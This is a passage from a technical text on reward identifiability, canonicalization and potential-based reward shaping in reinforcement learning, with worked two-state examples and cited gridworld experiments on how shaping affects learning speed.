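| Exact returns of full runs | Shaping with a potential of zero at every starting state; unreachable transitions |
| Noisy choices between full runs | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state; unreachable transitions |
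| Error-free choices between lotteries over full runs | The same changes as for noisy choices between full runs, and scale |
| Noisy choices between fragments | Impossible transitions only |
| Error-free choices between fragments | Scale and impossible transitions; in some environments, any change that preserves the order of the rewards and keeps zeros at zero |

A demonstrator who sometimes makes mistakes reveals more about the reward than one who always acts optimally. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βA*(s,a)), where A* is the action's advantage relative to the best policy and a higher β makes mistakes rarer. With β = 1 and reward R, this demonstrator switches 59% of the time in x and 53% in y. The log-odds of switching are 0.375 and 0.125, which is how much better switching is than staying in each state. An optimal demonstrator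 would show only that switching is better in both states. A policy has |S|(|A| − 1) free probabilities, the same as the number of dimensions left after removing shaping and redistribution.

This works only if the model of the demonstrator is right. Agents that maximize reward plus an entropy bonus also choose worse actions some of the time, but at different rates than Boltzmann-rational agents. Suppose an observer assumes that the switching frequencies given earlier for an entropy weight of 1 (60% in x and 52% in y) come from a Boltzmann-rational agent. The inferred advantages of switching relative to always staying are then about (0.57, −0.07) instead of (½, 0). Always switching is still best under the inferred reward, but always staying is now better than staying in x and switching in y, although these two policies tie under R.

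Skalse and Abate prove that assuming Boltzmann rationality guarantees recovery of the policy ordering only if the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, though the assumed value of β may be wrong. Under the same assumption, recovering the best policies requires only that the demonstrator sometimes take every action and take the best actions most often. An assumption of perfect optimality must be exactly right. If a demonstrator always picks the same one of several equally good actions, the data do not even determine the set of optimal policies.

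Choices between runs can reveal differences between reward functions that do not affect which policy is optimal. A run that starts in y and alternates between the states returns ⅔ under R but −4/3 under the shaped copy, while a run that stays in x returns 0 under both. People prefer the first run if they judge by R and the second if they judge by the shaped copy. Their choice reveals the difference in potential between the starting states, and canonicalization removes this difference.

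Error-free choices between outcomes can fail to show which action is best. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 1, while a gamble gives either 0 or g with equal probability, where g is greater than 1. People who never err rank the three outcomes the same way whether g is 1.5 or 3, but the gamble has the higher expected reward only if g is 3. Noisy choices would distinguish the two cases. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people choose an outcome with reward 1.5 over one with reward 1 about 62% of the time, and an outcome with reward 3 about 88% of the time. Error-free choices between lotteries would also distinguish them, since people could compare the gamble with the safe action directly.

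Demonstrations from more than one setting narrow the reward further. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied demonstrators who maximize reward plus entropy. They proved that demonstrations under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determine the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls the condition on the two settings "value-distinguishing". *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates it in terms of shaping. The reward cannot be identified if shaping it with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same shaped reward.

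To see how this works, suppose an observer watches the agent in the two-state world and again after someone has repaired the switch so that it always works. A change to the reward that goes unnoticed in both worlds must act like shaping with some potential Φ in the first and some potential Ψ in the second. Since "stay" has the same effect in both, Φ and Ψ must be equal. Cao and colleagues let the reward depend only on the state and action, so the added reward for switching from x must also be the same in both worlds:

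¼Φ(x) + ¼Φ(y) − Φ(x) = ½Φ(y) − Φ(x).

This gives Φ(x) = Φ(y), so the change only adds a constant. If the reward can also depend on the next state, as R does, the shaping term γΦ(s') − Φ(s) cannot be detected in either world, for any Φ. Adding more environments cannot rule it out as long as every demonstrator has the same discount factor. In this example, demonstrations under a second discount factor would again leave only a constant undetermined.

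Canonicalization cannot replace such data. Someone who sees an optimal agent always switch cannot tell whether its reward is R, the reward for any move, or the reward that gives −1 and −100 for staying. A learning algorithm will return one of these or another reward that fits the behavior. Canonicalization then identifies that reward's policy-ordering class, but no choice of state distribution, fixed policy or norm can show whether people intended that class.

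### Wrong discounts and wrong dynamics

Canonicalization also depends on settings that the analyst may get wrong. Suppose a designer shapes a reward with a discount of γ', and an analyst computes its EPIC form with a discount of γ. The shaping term splits into two parts:

γ'Φ(s') − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s') − Φ(s)] + (γ' − γ)Φ(s').

EPIC is linear and sends the part in brackets to zero. The other part depends only on the next state, so EPIC just subtracts its mean over the state distribution. What remains is

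(γ' − γ)(Φ(s') − E[Φ]).

If the potential is Φ(x) = 0 and Φ(y) = 2, with γ' = 0.6, γ = 0.5 and a uniform state distribution, the canonical form contains an extra 0.1 for every arrival in y and −0.1 for every arrival in x.

If the agent uses a discount of 0.5, EPIC correctly keeps this remainder, because the designer's term is not pure shaping for that agent. It makes arriving in y worth 0.2 more than arriving in x. With a potential of 3 on y, the difference would be 0.3, and the agent would do better to stay in y than to keep switching. If the agent uses 0.6 and the analyst has mistakenly assumed 0.5, the remainder is an error in the analysis.

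Even a small error in the shaping discount can change the return substantially. Some designers omit the discount and add Φ(s') − Φ(s), which is shaping with γ' = 1. The remainder is then (1 − γ)Φ(s') per step, before subtracting the mean. Over an endless run, its discounted sum is a weighted average of the potentials of the states the agent visits, because the weights (1 − γ)γᵗ add up to 1. So even if γ is 0.999, the agent can gain as much as the full range of Φ by staying in high-potential states.

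Skalse and Abate prove a limit on inferring rewards from behaviour when the inference method assumes a different discount factor from the demonstrator's. If shaping the reward does not change the behaviour, as in all the standard models, no such method can guarantee an inferred reward within a distance of 0.5 of the true one, on a scale where unrelated rewards are about 0.71 apart and opposite rewards are 1 apart. This holds however close the two discount factors are, provided the agent's actions have some effect on where it goes.

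The proof relies on potentials having no size limit. Let F be a shaping term for the demonstrator's discount. The rewards R + cF and R − cF then produce the same behaviour for any c. Under any other discount, F generally affects the ranking of policies. When c is large, cF dominates both rewards and makes them nearly opposite, so no inferred reward can be close to both. If the comparison uses the demonstrator's own discount, the same argument applies to shaping terms for the discount the method assumes. Wrong transition probabilities lead to the same result, with redistribution in place of shaping.

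These are worst cases, and a method that favours small rewards may never return anything like R + cF. The theorems rule out a guarantee based on behaviour alone, but they do not show that a slightly wrong discount usually does much damage.

### Episodes that end

Adding a constant to every reward is harmless only if all runs have the same length or never end. In an episode of T steps, a constant c adds c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) to the return, and the agent can often influence T. Suppose an agent can give up in one step or walk ten steps to a goal worth 1, without discounting. If each step gives −0.05, walking earns 0.5 and giving up earns −0.05. If each step gives −0.2, walking earns −1 and giving up earns −0.2, so the agent should give up. The two rewards differ only by a constant, which EPIC, mean-centering and the Pearson correlation all remove, so a comparison on the recorded steps alone would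 treat them as the same reward.

Modeling the end of the episode solves this problem. Skalse and colleagues treat it as a terminal state that the agent never leaves and where it earns zero reward. A per-step penalty then stops when the agent reaches that state, so the penalty is no longer constant over all transitions. As long as the comparison includes transitions to and from the terminal state, canonicalization preserves the difference between rewards with and without the penalty.

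As in the mountain car example, shaping requires a potential of zero at every terminal state. Otherwise the agent could increase its return by choosing when and where the episode ends. A canonicalization that averages over all states does not automatically meet this requirement. To train on its output in real episodes, one can merge all terminal states into one and then shift the potential by a constant so that it is zero there.

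Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, apply the rule to a learned potential. They train a network on a small vision language model's judgements of which of two camera images is closer to the goal. The potential is 0 at terminal states and between 0 and 0.9 elsewhere. The reward for reaching the goal is 1, so the last step's reward is still at least 0.1 after subtracting the previous state's potential.

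### Equivalent rewards and the speed of learning

Equivalent rewards can lead to very different training because a learning agent responds to individual rewards long before it finds a good policy. Many algorithms learn from the temporal-difference error r + γV(s') − V(s), where V is the current estimate of the values. Adding a shaping term to r and subtracting Φ from V leaves this error unchanged, so shaping in effect gives the learner Φ as its initial estimate of the values. The ideal Φ is the true optimal value function, which makes the optimal values under the shaped reward zero everywhere. If Φ is a poor estimate, the learner first has to correct it.

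Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured the effect in two navigation tasks on a 9×9 grid. The agent must pass through a single gap in a line of wall or lava to reach a goal in the opposite corner, and stepping into lava ends the episode with no reward. The original reward is paid only at the goal and is higher for shorter routes. They shaped it with the negative distance to the goal, measured either in a straight line or along the shortest open path. The agent saw only a 7×7 or 5×5 area around itself. For each combination, they ran PPO ten times with the same settings, for 3 million steps each.

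The shaped rewards are not quite equivalent to the original, because episodes stop after 324 steps and the agent may be anywhere when they do. With a discount of 0.99, about 4% of the final state's potential remains in the return. The table gives the average success rate over training, then the number of runs that never learned the task.

| Task and view | No shaping | Straight-line distance | Shortest-path distance |
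|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7×7 | 0.56, 1 run | 0.45, 3 runs | 0.84, none |
| Lava, 5×5 | 0.44, 2 runs | 0.45, 1 run | 0.79, none |
| Wall, 7×7 | 0.89, none | 0.90, none | 0.88, none |
| Wall, 5×5 | 0.94, none | 0.82, none | 0.65, 3 runs |

With lava, the shortest-path potential helped compared with no shaping, though the evidence is borderline with the larger view (p = 0.0499 after correction for multiple tests) and stronger with the smaller one (p = 0.007). Agents without shaping mostly failed because they could not find the gap, and this potential leads straight to it. The straight-line potential ignores the lava and gave no detectable benefit. In the wall task with the smaller view, it slowed learning (p = 0.002).

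Agents also died more often early in training with either potential. With the larger view, 23% of episodes in the first 500,000 steps ended in lava without shaping, 29% with the shortest-path potential and 53% with the straight-line one. Khabibullaev and Dandekar had predicted this from the rule that terminal potentials must be zero. Their potentials are negative everywhere else, so any step into a terminal state gives a bonus, even if that state is lava. Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava gives about 0.5 under the straight-line potential, while the best step towards the goal gives about 0.12. Over a whole episode, the discounted shaping terms add up to the same total whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so dying is never the better policy, but an untrained agent has not yet learned this.

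The three failed runs in the wall task got stuck in loops until time ran out. A negative potential adds a small bonus for every step spent away from the goal, and in these runs, running out of time gave a higher undiscounted reward (2.51 to 2.77) than reaching the goal (2.11 to 2.14). To test whether the bonus caused the loops, Khabibullaev and Dandekar raised the potential by 1 everywhere except at terminal states, which turns the bonus into a penalty. Two of ten runs still never learned, so the bonus alone does not explain the failures, and the cause remains unknown.

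They also tried a bonus for approaching the goal with no deduction for retreating, which is not potential shaping. None of the 20 agents trained this way learned either task, and nearly all their episodes ended in loops.

Müller and Kudenko argue that errors in a learned potential can only reduce the gain in learning speed, not make the final policy worse. This follows from the theory if training always reaches an optimal policy. With a fixed training budget, an agent may never reach one, as happened with the three agents that got stuck in loops with the shortest-path potential.
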